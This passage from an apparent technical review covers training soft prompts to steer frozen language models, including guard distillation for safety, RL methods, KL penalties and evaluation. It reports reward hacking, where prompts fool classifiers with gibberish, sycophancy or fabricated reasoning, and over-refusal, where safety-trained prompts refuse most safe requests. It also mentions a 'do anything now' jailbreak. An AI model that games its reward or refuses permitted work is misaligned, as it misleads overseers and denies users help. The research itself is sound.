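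The zeros in the last column are also a limitation, since a group of responses with equal scores provides no gradient for training the prompt. This matters most when the attribute is rare. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Without examples in its written prompt, the model got 0.08% of the answers right, and almost no group of samples produced a gradient. Adding three worked examples raised this to 18.3%, and training succeeded. If all questions were equally hard, a group of eight samples would contain at least one correct answer 0.6% of the time without the examples and 80% of the time with them. For a rare attribute, it would probably help to start from a written prompt that already produces it occasionally.

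Hou also degraded the checker. When the checker reversed 10% of its verdicts, training still kept 91% of its gain in one run and 106% in another. With a checker that tested only the answer's format, training kept 16% to 30% of the gain. Scattered mistakes seem to do less harm than consistent ones because they average out over many samples.

### Reinforcement learning with the backbone frozen

The clearest recent test of this approach on soft prompts comes from Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*. Their reward is a program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They trained two soft prompts of 32 vectors each, starting from the embeddings of written strategies, such as dividing the problem into exhaustive cases. For each question and each prompt, the model writes a small group of solutions. The reward for a solution is then compared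 with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, uses this rule. Dividing by the standard deviation is harmless when rewards are 0 or 1, but it would need care with a classifier, because in a group of two responses, scores of 0.91 and 0.90 would give the same advantages as scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

IMAX adds a bonus to keep the two prompts from becoming copies of each other. The language model processes the question and the solution, without the soft prompt, for a small classification head that predicts which prompt produced the solution. Solutions whose prompt is easier to identify get a slightly higher reward. Each round first updates the head with the prompts fixed, then the prompts with the head fixed. The language model's weights stay frozen throughout, and the finished system doesn't need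 the head.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, averaged over four solutions per problem. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy when GRPO updated the whole model.

| Model | Frozen model | Untrained strategy prompts | Trained prompts | Trained prompts with bonus | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.9% | 34.4% | 34.8% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
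| Qwen3-4B | 30.0% | 27.5% | 43.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 33.6% | 40.2% | 41.0% | 65.3% |

Reinforcement learning works for training a soft prompt, and IMAX used between a sixth and a third of the GPU time needed to train the whole model. But it achieved only 64% and 69% of the available improvement on the smaller models, and 23% on the largest.

It is less clear that the bonus caused the difference between the two prompt columns. In a separate run on the smallest model, Xu and colleagues trained a single prompt. With one prompt there is nothing to guess, so the bonus is always zero and the run is ordinary GRPO. It reached 40.3%, which is closer to the 42.3% with the bonus than to the 34.8% of ordinary GRPO with two prompts.

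One of the study's main reported gains is also wrong. According to the text, GRPO raised the smallest model's chance of solving an AMC competition problem within four attempts from 46.04% to 69.22%. According to the results table, however, 46.04% is the score after training the whole model, and the frozen model scored 68.22%, so the real gain is one percentage point.

### A guarded system as the teacher

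Alfarra and colleagues distil a system that already behaves as intended but is too demanding to run on a phone. In this system, the frozen model writes a response y, and a guard model estimates the probability α that the request-response pair is safe. The user receives y with probability α, and otherwise a fixed refusal, "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter."

This teacher differs from the target distribution defined by Bayes' rule. Suppose the frozen model gives a good answer 60% of the time and a harmful one 40% of the time, and the guard scores them 0.95 and 0.05. The target distribution would be 97% good answers and 3% harmful ones. The guarded system returns the good answer 57% of the time, the harmful one 2% of the time and the refusal 41% of the time. It works like rejection sampling that returns a refusal after one rejected sample instead of drawing another.

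Training needs a collection of user requests but no labels or model answers. Each step goes as follows.

1. The frozen model, without the soft prompt, writes a response y to a request.
2. The guard returns α.
3. The frozen model, now with the soft prompt, computes the log-probability of y and that of the refusal.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the soft prompt to reduce the loss

−α · min(0, log q(y) − log α) − (1 − α) · min(0, log q(refusal) − log(1 − α))

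If the guard approves the response with α = 0.98, nearly all the weight is on the first term, which raises the probability of the original answer. If α is 0.2, most of the weight is on the refusal. The min function stops training from raising a response's probability further once it is high enough, which here means 0.8 for the refusal. The original answer hardly ever becomes likely enough, since any particular answer of a hundred tokens has a tiny probability.

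### The guarantee and the KL variant

The loss comes from the total variation distance between the teacher's distribution p and the prompted model's distribution q:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(r) − q(r)|

It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no response in common. The guarantee concerns any score φ that assigns each response a number between −1 and 1:

|average of φ under p − average of φ under q| ≤ 2 · D(p, q)

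If the distance were 0.03, the prompted model's average score could differ from the teacher's by at most 0.06, whatever the score measured. For a yes-or-no judgement, counted as 1 or 0, the limit would equal the distance, which is 3 percentage points here.

The theorem is correct, and it would be a strong assurance if the distance were known. But the study doesn't estimate the distance, so the theorem gives no specific bound for the trained prompts. The training loss can't supply an estimate either, because it compares the prompted model with one sampled response at a time. Suppose a harmless question has a thousand equally likely good answers, all of which the guard approves. A prompt that changed nothing would match the teacher perfectly, so the distance would be 0. Yet it would give each sampled answer a probability of only 0.001, so the upper bound behind the loss would be 0.999.

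Alfarra and colleagues also tried minimizing KL(p‖q). This comes with a looser guarantee, in which √(2 · KL) takes the place of 2 · D. A KL divergence of 0.02 would allow the averages to differ by 0.2. Written out for a sampled response, the part of the KL loss that depends on the prompt is

−α · log q(y) − (1 − α) · log q(refusal)

These are the same two terms without the min functions. The two methods therefore differ mainly in whether the push towards refusal stops.

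### Safety gains and running costs

The experiments used four instruction-following models: Llama 3 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The researchers stored all weights in 4 bits, as one would on a phone. They trained 100 vectors in a single pass through 10,000 requests from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as the guard. The loss levelled off after about 200 updates. They tested on the 400 harmful requests of HarmBench and measured the share of responses that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 judged safe. This evaluator comes from the same family as the guard used in training and may make the same errors.

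The smallest Llama scored 71% alone and 99% with the guard. The soft prompt without the guard raised the scores of Gemma 2 and the larger Llama by 20%. Training on 5,000 requests from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, helped less. The gains were also smaller on other tests: a little over 5% on a collection of jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's safeguards) and a little over 1% on BeaverTails itself. Against one well-known jailbreak, which tells the model that it can now do anything, the larger Llama's share of safe responses rose from 37% to 77%.

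The next table shows the computation each model needs per generated token, in billions of operations, when the text is 512 tokens long, and how much the soft prompt or the guard adds.

| Model | Model alone | Added by soft prompt | Added by guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 2.15 | 0.20 (9%) | 2.45 (114%) |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 2.84 | 0.26 (9%) | 2.44 (86%) |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 4.55 | 0.45 (10%) | 2.45 (54%) |
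| Llama 3, 3B | 6.24 | 0.56 (9%) | 2.44 (39%) |

The soft prompt adds proportionally less computation for longer texts. The guard uses about the same amount of computation with any main model, so it more than doubles the total for the smallest model but adds much less than half for the largest. The guard increases memory use by 30% to 100%, and the prompt increases it by less than 1%. The case for removing the guard is therefore strongest for very small models and weakens quickly as the main model grows.

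In two of the published examples of the gains, the plain model begins to answer a request that the prompted model refuses. One request is about how a character from *Brave New World* might persuade a friend to help them cheat in an exam, and the other is about how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago. Many people would consider either answer harmless. The refusals don't use the sentence from training. One reads "I can't help with that" and offers other help, so the prompt seems to have brought out the model's own way of refusing.

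### Comparing the objectives

Alfarra and colleagues also trained the same 100 vectors with ordinary prompt tuning on the dataset's text, which they call perplexity optimization, and with REINFORCE, using the guard's score as the reward. They tried several learning rates for each. On HarmBench, KL and total variation gave similar, large safety gains, while REINFORCE gave a marginal one. Perplexity optimization improved safety slightly at low learning rates and reduced it at high ones.

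To measure usefulness, they ran the larger Llama on a smartphone. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K contains school math problems. The last column comes from a separate test on 2,000 requests labelled safe in BeaverTails, where they counted refusals by matching typical phrases.

| Objective | IFEval | GSM8K | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 68.9% | 52.5% | 27.3% |
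| Perplexity | 42.7% | 19.3% | not reported |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 54.9% | not reported |
| KL | 67.7% | 45.1% | 84.6% |
| Total variation | 65.4% | 48.5% | 36.1% |

The study's claim that both forms of distillation cause only a minimal loss of usefulness is hard to accept for KL, which lowered GSM8K accuracy from 52.5% to 45.1%. The model lost one in seven of the problems it used to solve. With total variation it lost about one in thirteen. If the researchers used all 1,319 test problems, the KL drop is nearly four standard errors and the total variation drop about two, so the second could partly be chance. However, total variation did worse than KL on IFEval, with a loss of 3.5 points.

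The refusals are a bigger problem. A model that refuses 85% of safe requests isn't much use, yet it gets a high safety score almost automatically because the evaluator counts a refusal as safe. The problem doesn't show up in the GSM8K and IFEval scores, presumably because hardly any of their questions look dangerous. The cause may be that the KL loss has no stopping point and keeps raising the probability of the refusal after it is likely enough. The refusal is also one short sentence that appears throughout training, so it is much easier to learn than thousands of different answers. In theory the other loss term should balance this, but a small prompt trained in a single pass may never get that far.

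Total variation did much better. Its 36.1% is almost the same as the 35.9% for the model with the guard in place, so the prompt copied the teacher closely, including the guard's tendency to reject safe responses. In the appendix's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the KL prompt reduced the smallest Llama's usefulness by 20%, a loss the researchers call significant. They chose the learning rates for the comparison of objectives by adding the safety score to MMLU accuracy, which would tend to make all the methods look somewhat better.

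The appendix also compares prompts of 10, 50, 150 and 200 vectors. The longer ones were safer but took more computation, so the researchers chose 100 as a compromise.

### Was reinforcement learning given a fair chance?

Alfarra and colleagues also tested PPO, which limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities and subtracts a learned baseline. PPO brought the smaller Llama's HarmBench score to 75%, about 4 points above its score of 71% without any prompt. The gains were larger when measured from models with untrained, random soft prompts, with scores rising from 49.75% to 75% for the smaller Llama and from 46.25% to 71.5% for the larger one. But the random vectors had made the smaller model much less safe, and PPO mostly repaired that damage.

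The random start also interfered with the KL penalty, which was meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour. When the researchers measured divergence from the model with random vectors, the penalty kept the model near an arbitrary starting point. They also tried measuring it from the model without a soft prompt, but training then worked only with a penalty so small that it had practically no effect. Starting from the embeddings of a sensible written prompt, as Xu and colleagues did, might have avoided both problems.

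The appendix lists PPO learning rates of at most 0.0000009, while distillation used 0.0006 to 0.003. Xu and colleagues successfully trained their prompts by reinforcement learning at 0.0005, more than 500 times the highest PPO rate. REINFORCE was given the same range of rates as distillation, but the study mentions no baseline for it. These experiments show that distillation was easier to get working, which matters a lot in practice, but they are weak evidence that a well-tuned policy gradient would fail.

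### Why distillation may still have the advantage

A reward carries little information. If a 100-token response scores 0.3, REINFORCE makes all its tokens more or less likely together, because the score doesn't identify which of them lowered it. Distillation gives the prompt a target for every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as providing a fixed number of bits per response, and distillation as providing a number that grows with the response's length.

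The company measured the difference with low-rank adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics took 70 steps, and distilling the result back into the original model reached the same level in fewer than 10, with 50 to 100 times less computation. In this version of distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, whereas Alfarra and colleagues train on texts that the frozen model generated. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to produce the teacher by reinforcement learning.

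The results on soft prompts support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues' 32-vector prompts captured between a quarter and two thirds of the gain on MATH-500, while a distilled prompt of the same length recovered 90% of a teacher's gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The models and the amount of training differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a 32-vector prompt can evidently encode more than Xu and colleagues' prompts learned through reinforcement learning.

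Based on their experiments in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend using rewards to train models that can discover better behaviour, and a teacher's token-by-token guidance to compress that behaviour into smaller models. Safety is an unusually easy case because the desired behaviour, a refusal, is known in advance and doesn't have to be discovered. A guard and one fixed refusal sentence are therefore enough to serve as the teacher.

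For most other attributes there is no such sentence. If a classifier rejects a review as too negative, replacing it with an apology doesn't make it positive. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that a guard with several categories could trigger different replacements, such as rewriting a toxic answer to remove the toxicity, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test sampling several responses and training on one that the guard classifies as safe. This would bring the teacher closer to the target distribution, and the prompt might learn to answer safely instead of refusing. Zhang and colleagues filtered their teachers' answers in a similar way, and the filter didn't have to be very accurate. When only 69% of the training answers were correct, the prompt recovered 90.5% of the teacher's gain, compared with 96.1% when all of them were correct.

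The researchers tested guard distillation only on models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. They did not attack the prompt directly, but they expect that someone with full access to the model could get around it. The prompt is also trained to refuse at the start of a response but not to stop halfway, which is what Tang and colleagues designed their prompt to do.

### What each training route needs

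All the routes need gradients through the frozen model, and every classifier had to be trained on labelled examples. The table lists what else each route requires.

| Route | Gradient through the classifier | Shared vocabulary | Labelled text for the prompt | Sampling during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on texts with the attribute | No classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Classifier's gradient through soft text (PPP) | Yes | Yes | No, only openings | No, soft continuations |
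| Classifier on hidden states (DRO) | Yes | No | Yes, labelled requests | Only beforehand |
| Scored next tokens (DisCup) | No | No | No, any suitable text | No |
| Policy gradient (REINFORCE, GRPO, PPO) | No | No | No, only requests | Yes, from the prompted model |
| Guard distillation | No | No | No, only requests | Yes, from the frozen model |

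## When the prompt satisfies the classifier but not the aim

A text classifier learns from text that people have written and labelled, such as film reviews or forum comments, and its scores may be quite accurate on similar text. Training a soft prompt moves the frozen model's output towards whatever text scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. For example, a sentiment classifier might rate "superb superb delight" above any real review, even though no reviewer writes that way.

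Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish two ways in which this kind of optimization can fall short. The first is noise in the score. If a score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both vary equally, a text that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in quality. Selecting by score still improves quality, but by half as much as the score rises. The second problem arises when the selected texts fall outside the range of the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. If longer answers were always better in that data, the classifier may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Further optimization can then make the text worse, and Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

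### The fluency loss and what happens without it

Ajwani and colleagues found that their prompts soon fooled the classifier while making the output less coherent, so they added the fluency loss. They also trained prompts without it for comparison. They measured style accuracy with an external classifier.

| Task | Style accuracy without / with fluency loss | Perplexity without / with | Dist-1 without / with |
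|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-5) | 35% / 61% | 60.3 / 25.0 | 0.82 / 0.84 |
| Yelp reviews | 42% / 57% | 81.7 / 20.6 | 0.38 / 0.90 |
| Formality | 77% / 82% | 64.9 / 24.9 | 0.57 / 0.82 |
| Toxicity | 45% / 59% | 96.6 / 26.2 | 0.47 / 0.67 |

Style accuracy was higher with the fluency loss on all four tasks, so adding the loss did not reduce control. On Yelp reviews, the prompt trained without it reached 42%, compared with 40% for the model with no prompt, so training against one classifier barely raised accuracy as measured by another. Omitting the loss also damaged the text differently across tasks. On Yelp, fewer than four words in ten were distinct, while the film reviews stayed varied but became much less probable under the scoring model.

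With 64 test openings, the accuracy differences for formality and toxicity could be due to chance, and the difference for Yelp is borderline. The changes in perplexity are too large and consistent to be chance. The study doesn't report the training classifier's own scores, so the gap between the two classifiers can't be measured directly. Some control may also have been lost because training used soft blends of tokens, while ordinary generation uses single tokens.

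To compute the fluency loss, the method has the frozen model continue each opening again without the prompt. It takes the cross-entropy between the prompted and unprompted predictions at each step, averages it over the continuation, and adds the average, multiplied by a weight λ, to the classifier's loss. Ajwani and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.05 to 0.5 and got the best results with 0.15.

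### Why a KL penalty leads to the target distribution

The fluency loss resembles a KL penalty. As the background section noted, training with such a penalty aims at the target distribution, and a short derivation shows why. Let q(x) be the probability of a text under the prompted model and p(x) its probability under the frozen model. Training maximizes the average log-score minus the penalty:

J(q) = Σ q(x) · log p(a|x) − λ · Σ q(x) · log [q(x) / p(x)]

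Both sums run over all texts, so they can be combined:

J(q) = −λ · Σ q(x) · log [q(x) / (p(x) · p(a|x)^(1/λ))]

The expression in the inner brackets already has the form of the target distribution, but its values don't sum to 1. Call their sum Z, and let p\*(x) be the expression divided by Z. Then

J(q) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(q‖p\*)

Z does not depend on the prompt. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal, so J is largest when q equals p\*.

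Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that for any reward r, the best distribution is proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/λ). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that take a series of actions. The reward has to be the logarithm of the classifier's score to produce the Bayesian target. If the reward were the score itself and λ = 1, "great" in the three-word example would gain on "awful" by a factor of only exp(0.90 − 0.05), or 2.3, instead of 18.

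The same example shows what the penalty prevents.

| Distribution | Average log-score | KL from frozen model | Log-score minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, unchanged | −1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Target distribution | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Always "great" | −0.1 | 1.6 | −1.7 |

Without the penalty, the best choice is to write "great" every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it, because any probability given to the second-best text lowers the average reward.

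The penalty also limits the effect of a classifier's mistakes. A score can't exceed 1, so at the optimum no text becomes more than 1/Z times as likely as before. In the example, 1/Z is about 2 when λ = 1, so gibberish that the frozen model would write once in a trillion texts would appear at most about twice in a trillion, even if the classifier gave it a perfect score. A smaller λ weakens this protection. At λ = 0.15, the score is raised to the power 6.7, "great" gets 86% of the probability, and the limit rises to 8.6.

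### How the fluency loss differs from a KL penalty

This guarantee doesn't apply to the fluency loss, which is an average over token positions, whereas the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is a sum. For a continuation of 20 tokens, a weight of 0.15 on the average equals a weight of 0.0075 on the sum. A true KL penalty with that weight would raise the classifier's score to the power 133.

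Cross-entropy also differs from KL divergence by an entropy term. If its target is the prompted distribution q, it equals KL(q‖p) plus the entropy of q, so minimizing it favors predictable output as well as closeness to the frozen model. In the three-word example, leaving the frozen model unchanged gives a cross-entropy of 1.03, but always writing "fine" gives 0.69. If the target is the unprompted distribution, the entropy term is constant and this problem disappears. The description of the method doesn't specify which distribution is the target.

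The biggest difference is that the two runs no longer share a context once their texts differ. Suppose the prompted model continues "The service was" with "superb" and the unprompted model with "slow". The loss then compares the prediction after "superb" with the prediction after "slow", so a fluent continuation of the first can incur a large penalty just because it would be a strange continuation of the second. A real KL penalty would compare the predictions with and without the prompt after the same words, by also running the frozen model on the prompted text without the prompt.

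The method's version has a practical advantage, since the unprompted run never changes and could be stored. It also clearly helped in the experiments, perhaps because staying close to any fluent text discourages gibberish. But it ties each continuation to one text, so it probably also hinders wording changes that the attribute requires. DisCup protects fluency differently, by having the classifier select only among tokens that are already likely under the frozen model.

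### How far one can optimize against a learned judge

Measuring over-optimization normally requires a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

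One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method the true gain followed

gain = d · (α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since KL is d squared, using four times the best amount of KL cancels the whole improvement. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

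Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve the true score that reinforcement learning reached at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. The result is compatible with the derivation above, which only describes the best distribution according to the flawed judge. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable, while training that rewarded variety without reference to the original model was fragile and over-optimized severely at one model size. Staying close to the original model therefore seems to protect against over-optimization in a way that rewarding variety alone doesn't.

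Methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the scaling law for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, and that correcting for response length didn't remove the decline in quality.

The amount of data used to train the judge also limits the gain. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a bound under which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more divergence brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge, proxy judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters,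 and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. Plain log M fitted the results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

None of these experiments involved training a soft prompt, so their KL limits may not transfer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. A small prompt is therefore not necessarily safe, and the GPT-2 prompts were evidently large enough to ruin the text.

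The GPT-2 failures were at least easy to notice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists long-winded answers, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning among the ways current models satisfy a flawed reward. All of these can be fluent, so perplexity wouldn't detect them.

### Errors the prompt inherits

Staying close to the frozen model doesn't help when the classifier is wrong about ordinary text. Suppose 10% of a model's texts mention a minority group and none of them are toxic. Suppose also that the classifier gives these texts a 0.60 probability of being harmless and gives all others 0.95. In the target distribution, the share of texts that mention the group falls from 10% to 6.6% with λ = 1, and to 0.5% with λ = 0.15. The training objective rewards this unintended change.

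Toxicity classifiers make such mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the human labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Words for identities cause a related problem. They appear so often in the abusive comments used for training that the classifier treats them as a sign of abuse.

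Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods of steering GPT-2 Medium with such classifiers, including PPLM and GeDi, and measured how well the steered models still predicted harmless tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in mainstream American English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger steering widened the gap. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English tweets as on equivalent mainstream ones, and with GeDi at high strength the ratio approached 400. Crowdworkers also rated the steered models' continuations of African American English lower on topic, fluency and style. Xu and colleagues expect prompts and sentiment control to have the same problem. They didn't test a prompt trained by a classifier,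 but the arithmetic above gives good reason to think they are right.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used several methods to reduce toxicity in a 1.4-billion-parameter model and scored the results with Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the texts that the classifier still rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the flagged texts contained the word "gay". Further training against such a classifier would mostly remove acceptable text.

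Part of the problem is that Perspective API was trained on forum and discussion comments, and Welbl and colleagues point out that scoring a language model's output is outside its intended use. The usual practice of cutting text off after 20 tokens can also cause errors, because a harmless word cut short may look like an insult. Soft prompt training with short, fixed-length continuations runs the same risk.

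Recent reward models and text filters still make errors on dialect, and the errors don't always go in the same direction. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found reward models 4% less accurate on African American texts than on mainstream ones, and often biased against them. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), most reward models were sensitive to dialect, but the direction of each one's preference changed with the topic. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the errors. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared dialect with an equivalent amount of misspelling in requests to image generators. The misspellings hardly affected the text filters, but several dialects changed their error rates substantially. A developer therefore has to test the classifier on the kinds of text the model will write, because adding a constant to the score for one dialect won't fix the problem.

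### Training away from uncertain scores

A classifier is often least reliable near its decision threshold. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a model to avoid being filtered can push its responses to just inside that threshold, where small errors let harmful text through and block harmless text. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold in either direction:

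reward = usefulness + |t − 0.5|

Here, t is the guard model's probability that the response is unsafe, and a separate reward model provides the usefulness score. They trained low-rank adapters by reinforcement learning on 7,880 requests, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard as the classifier. Harmfulness fell for all four language models. Helpfulness rose significantly for two and didn't change significantly for the other two.

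They also trained with the guard's term alone, which is closer to training a soft prompt with only a classifier. A language model judged the responses of the whole system, including the filter.

| Model | Helpfulness before / after | Harmfulness before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 2.13 / 1.40 | 0.27 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 2.72 / 2.75 | 0.19 / 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 2.63 / 2.67 | 0.07 / 0.01 |
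| Qwen2.5, 14B | 2.77 / 2.80 | 0.14 / 0.05 |

The smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. A refusal is clearly safe, so it earns nearly the full reward even if the model doesn't understand the request. Ball and Haupt suspect that the model lacked the capacity to do better. Helpfulness also depended on the quality of the guard. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter guard, its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. With a 125-million-parameter guard, it fell from 3.02 to 2.71.

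The method rewards a clearly harmful response as much as a clearly safe one because it assumes a filter will catch the harmful one. This reward would be dangerous for Alfarra and colleagues' purpose, since they trained their soft prompt so that a phone could do without the guard. Training would then have to reward only confidently safe responses, which would again encourage the model to refuse.

Boundary Guidance also offers little protection against the exploitation described at the start of this section, because a sentiment classifier may give gibberish a score of 0.99, far from any threshold. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could increase harms that the guard misclassifies with high confidence.

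### Measuring whether the prompt achieved its aim

The most direct test for exploitation is to record two scores throughout training, one from the training classifier and one from an independent evaluator. If the first keeps rising after the second has levelled off, training has gone on too long. The evaluator should come from another model family and be trained on different labelled data, so it is less likely to share the training classifier's mistakes. But a second classifier isn't enough. Welbl and colleagues filtered responses with one classifier and evaluated them with another, and people still disagreed with the evaluator about most of the high-scoring texts.

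Human ratings need planning because failures become rare after steering. Welbl and colleagues included more texts with high toxicity scores among the 300 they collected for each setting, then weighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three people rated each text. The ratings changed one of their conclusions. The automatic measure flagged toxic continuations from the heavily filtered model for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in mainstream English. Human raters found similarly low toxicity for both, although they could have missed a small difference with only 100 samples per group.

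Raters should also judge properties that the training didn't target. Xu and colleagues showed people one continuation from plain GPT-2 and one from a steered model, and asked separately which was less toxic, more fluent, closer to the topic and closer in style. The answers about topic showed that all the steered models tended to change the subject after text in African American English. An easier check is to count words typical of the classifier's training data in continuations of unrelated openings, as Zhang and Song did with film vocabulary.

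Many published differences between methods are too small for their tests to detect. If two methods have style accuracies near 60%, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points takes about 740 independent openings per method. A safety test with no failures doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. After 64 successes in a row, the rate could plausibly be as high as 4.6%, and after 400, as high as 0.7%. Retraining the prompt from different random starting values would show whether the result depends on a lucky run.

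Soft prompts can also improve the evaluator. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained 32 vectors to make frozen language models rate customer-service responses as people had. They trained a separate prompt for each of three properties, bias, toxicity and personalization, using 9,615 training examples and 1,941 test examples, each rated by three annotators. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. For the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, agreement on toxicity rose from −0.75 to 0.74. The 9-billion-parameter version agreed with people better than two commercial GPT models did on all three properties.

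The baselines were unusually weak, which makes the gains look larger. With a short rubric, the 9-billion-parameter model had an α of −0.40 for toxicity, but giving it the annotators' full guidelines raised this to 0.76. The soft prompts did better still, although the researchers used the test data to choose the better of two starting methods for each prompt. It therefore makes sense to try the full guidelines before training anything.

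A fitted judge also needs checking whenever the kind of text changes. On ToxiGen, the best toxicity judge reached an α of 0.62 and the next best 0.41. The training labels were average ratings, so a judge can reproduce the annotators' shared prejudices along with their good judgement. If a developer uses this judge to train a steering prompt, the judge's scores can no longer test that prompt independently.

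## Control compared with written prompts

When Janusko and colleagues gave their 9-billion-parameter judge the annotators' full guidelines, most of the soft prompt's advantage on toxicity disappeared. The same can happen in steering, because a trained prompt adds less when the model would already follow a written one well.

Ajwani and colleagues measured their lead over written instructions and examples on GPT-2 Large, which was trained to continue web text but not to follow instructions. A large margin on that model is little guide to the margin on a current one. For example, in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) had GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter instruction-trained Llama 3 rewrite Yelp reviews with the opposite sentiment. They scored the rewrites from 0 to 100 by multiplying automatic ratings of style, fluency and preserved content. With ordinary written examples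 as the prompt, GPT-2 scored 4.6 and Llama 54.4. PromptQuine, their automatic prompt search, raised GPT-2 to 33.3 and Llama to 61.0, a sevenfold increase for GPT-2 but only 12% for Llama. Llama is also larger and learned from more text, so instruction training isn't the only difference.

### Written prompts grow stronger with model size

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested written prompts for controlling summaries on thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for a summary and added a short phrase, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints". The study compared these prompts with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it generates text. It did not test soft prompts, so it does not show how written prompts compare with trained ones.

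On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the positive phrase moved the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the negative phrase moved it to −0.30. A steering vector of moderate strength had a similar effect, and doubling its strength raised sentiment to 0.79. Asking the 1-billion-parameter model to focus on a particular topic had almost no effect, but the same request worked on the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Requests for simpler or more complex language worked at all three sizes, and more strongly on the larger models. Overall, activation steering was stronger than written prompts on small models and about equal to them on large ones.

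The written prompts hardly affected the quality of the summaries, whereas strong steering vectors caused repetition and invented facts. Combining the two gave the strongest control. However, written prompts asking for toxic language produced it in only a small minority of summaries. Safety training is probably the reason, which suggests that instructions do not easily override behavior that training deliberately built in.

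Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts also improve with model size, so these results don't prove that written prompts overtake soft prompts. Given the results, though, a developer should test a good written prompt on the actual model before training anything.

### Training a vector to replace an instruction

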